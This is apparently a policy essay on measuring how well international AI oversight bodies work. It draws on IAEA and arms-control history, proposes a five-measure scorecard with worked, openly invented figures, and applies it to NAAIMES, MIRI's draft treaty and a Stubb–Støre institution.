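The inspectors had done their assigned job of confirming that declared material was where Iraq said it was, but nobody was regularly assigned to look for undeclared sites. The IAEA could ask for a "special inspection" beyond the declared sites, but before 1991 it had never used this power to visit an undeclared one. In 1997, 40 years after the agency was founded, its Board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which states declare more of their nuclear activities and give inspectors access to more places. An AI body could avoid the same mistake by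 assigning somebody from the start to search for undeclared data centres.

### How a count of members misleads

The easiest way to get more members is to ask less of them. A government gives up almost nothing by signing a treaty that requires nothing new, and it can still announce that it supports AI safety. Offering assistance also attracts members, as the environmental treaties show. A broad agreement can still impose serious obligations, as the chemical convention does by requiring states to destroy weapons. But the number of members alone doesn't distinguish it from the biological convention.

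A low membership count can also make an agreement look much less important than it is. Gilligan points out that the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in 1947 with only 23 members, but they were about 60% of the world's market economies and had a much larger share of world trade.

### How a list of tasks misleads

States find it easier to divide up work when they already agree, so a careful division may be a sign of goodwill instead of a cause of success. Suppose there are 20 agreements, ten among friendly states and ten among rivals. Friendly states succeed 80% of the time and rivals 20%, whether or not they assign tasks in detail. Eight of the friendly groups assign tasks, but only two of the rival groups do. The success rates are then

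- With assigned tasks: (8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2) / 10 = 68%
- Without assigned tasks: (2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 10 = 32%

In this example, assigning tasks seems to double the chance of success but actually has no effect. In real treaties, the effect is probably somewhere between none and a doubling, because inspectors do better work when they know their job.

Trust can also reduce the number of tasks. Under START I, an earlier American–Soviet treaty, inspectors monitored certain missile plants around the clock and could check any vehicle large enough to hold a missile. New START dropped this monitoring. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it was expensive and that the two countries had come to trust each other more. Counting tasks would therefore rate New START lower for a change that may partly reflect better relations.

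A task may also be assigned but never performed, as with the OPCW's unused challenge inspections and the special inspections that the IAEA could have requested in Iraq. Before counting a task, an assessor should ask who does it, who pays, and when that person or laboratory last did it successfully.

### A scorecard

Five measurements would avoid most of these errors, and a body could begin collecting them in its first year or two.

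**Coverage** is, as before, the share of compute that the body actually checks.

**Working tasks** are those with a named performer that has funding and has passed a realistic test. The earlier table listed ten tasks, from agreeing what counts as a breach to paying for the work, and the score is the percentage that meet all three conditions. If all ten have a named performer, six of the performers have funding and three of those six have passed a realistic test, the score is 30%.

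**Time from alert to finding** starts when someone reports a suspicion and ends when the body decides whether a breach took place. Until there are real cases, an outside team could hold surprise drills and record how many finish within a deadline. For a ten-week training run, 70 days is the longest deadline that makes sense. The same drills would show how often the body misses a breach or accuses an innocent state.

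**Acceptance by non-performers** is the share, among states with no technical task, that would act on a finding, for instance by stopping chip exports. Until a real case arises, the body can only ask these states what they would do. After that, it should count how many acted.

**Survival of one member's exit** is the share of coverage that would remain if the most important member left. The calculation should also exclude any state that would leave as a result.

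To see how the scorecard works, suppose state A has 50% of the world's compute, its rival B has 30% and all other states have 20%. A broad body has 150 members, but A opens only 30% of its capacity to inspectors and B 20%, while the others open 90%. A narrow body consists of A, B and four other states that together hold 10% of the world's compute. A and B each open 80% of their capacity, and the other four open 90%.

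- Broad body: 0.50 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.39
- Narrow body: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.73

If A leaves either body, B leaves too, because B will not restrain its companies alone. Coverage then falls to 0.18 for the broad body, 46% of what it had, and to 0.09 for the narrow body, 12% of what it had. These numbers, like the others in this table, are invented.

| Measurement | Broad body | Narrow body |
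|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 39% | 73% |
| Working tasks, out of ten | 30% | 60% |
| Drills that reach a finding within 70 days | 20% | 80% |
| States without a technical task that would act on a finding | 70% | 30% |
| Coverage left after the most important member's exit | 46% | 12% |

Combining these figures into a single total would mostly reflect the preferences of whoever calculated it, because nobody can say objectively which weights are right. With equal weights, the narrow body averages 51% and the broad body 41%. If acceptance and survival count double, the broad body leads by 46% to 42%.

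The separate rows are more useful because they show what each body needs to fix. The narrow body works well but could collapse as suddenly as New START did. It might ask a third country to keep copies of its records, and let more states watch its inspections. The broad body has the goodwill of many governments but checks too little. It should next negotiate better access with A and B, since recruiting another 20 small members would hardly change any row.

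A body should also set a minimum score for each row, because a high score in one cannot always make up for a very low score in another. For example, excellent analysts are of little use if coverage is 2%, and even complete coverage does not help much if no finding arrives within a year.

### What the scorecard shows about AI today

Few of the boxes can be filled in for existing institutions and proposals. This table covers the network of national AI institutes and two very different proposals: MIRI's draft treaty and the institution that the leaders of Finland and Norway have asked UN members to consider.

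| Measurement | NAAIMES | MIRI's draft treaty | Stubb–Støre institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | None, as there is no rule to check | None yet; up to 82% if only the United States and China joined and opened everything | None yet; depends on who joins |
| Working tasks | At most two of ten: analysing models and developing methods | None; several have a named performer, but nobody has tested one | None; the call names no performers |
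| Time from alert to finding | No alerts to handle | Deadlines for explanations and access, but none for a finding | Not stated |
| Acceptance by non-performers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Survival of one member's exit | Good for tests of downloadable models, doubtful for frontier models | Poor if either power left | Cannot be judged yet |

NAAIMES is the only one of the three with a track record. Its institutes have staff and budgets and have run three joint exercises, but these compared the institutes' results without setting a pass mark, so a strict assessor might conclude that none of its tasks are working. The second exercise went ahead without the United States, which is limited evidence that NAAIMES could survive a US absence. The British institute's temporary loss of access to new American models suggests that this would not extend to work on frontier systems.

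MIRI's draft would score well on the tasks it assigns, but it has no results to judge yet. Judging a proposal by results is a little harsh, since nobody can test an inspectorate before it exists, but governments should know the difference between assigned tasks and results before they rely on one. The Stubb–Støre call's strength is its breadth of support. Its endorsement by twenty-two leaders shows interest in having an institution, but not that any of them would act on its findings.

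Two of the blanks would take little effort to fill. One member of NAAIMES could hide a dangerous ability in a downloadable model and raise an alert, giving the other institutes 70 days to agree on what they had found. Before the test, the network could ask governments without an institute whether they would believe the answer, and ask again once they had seen it.
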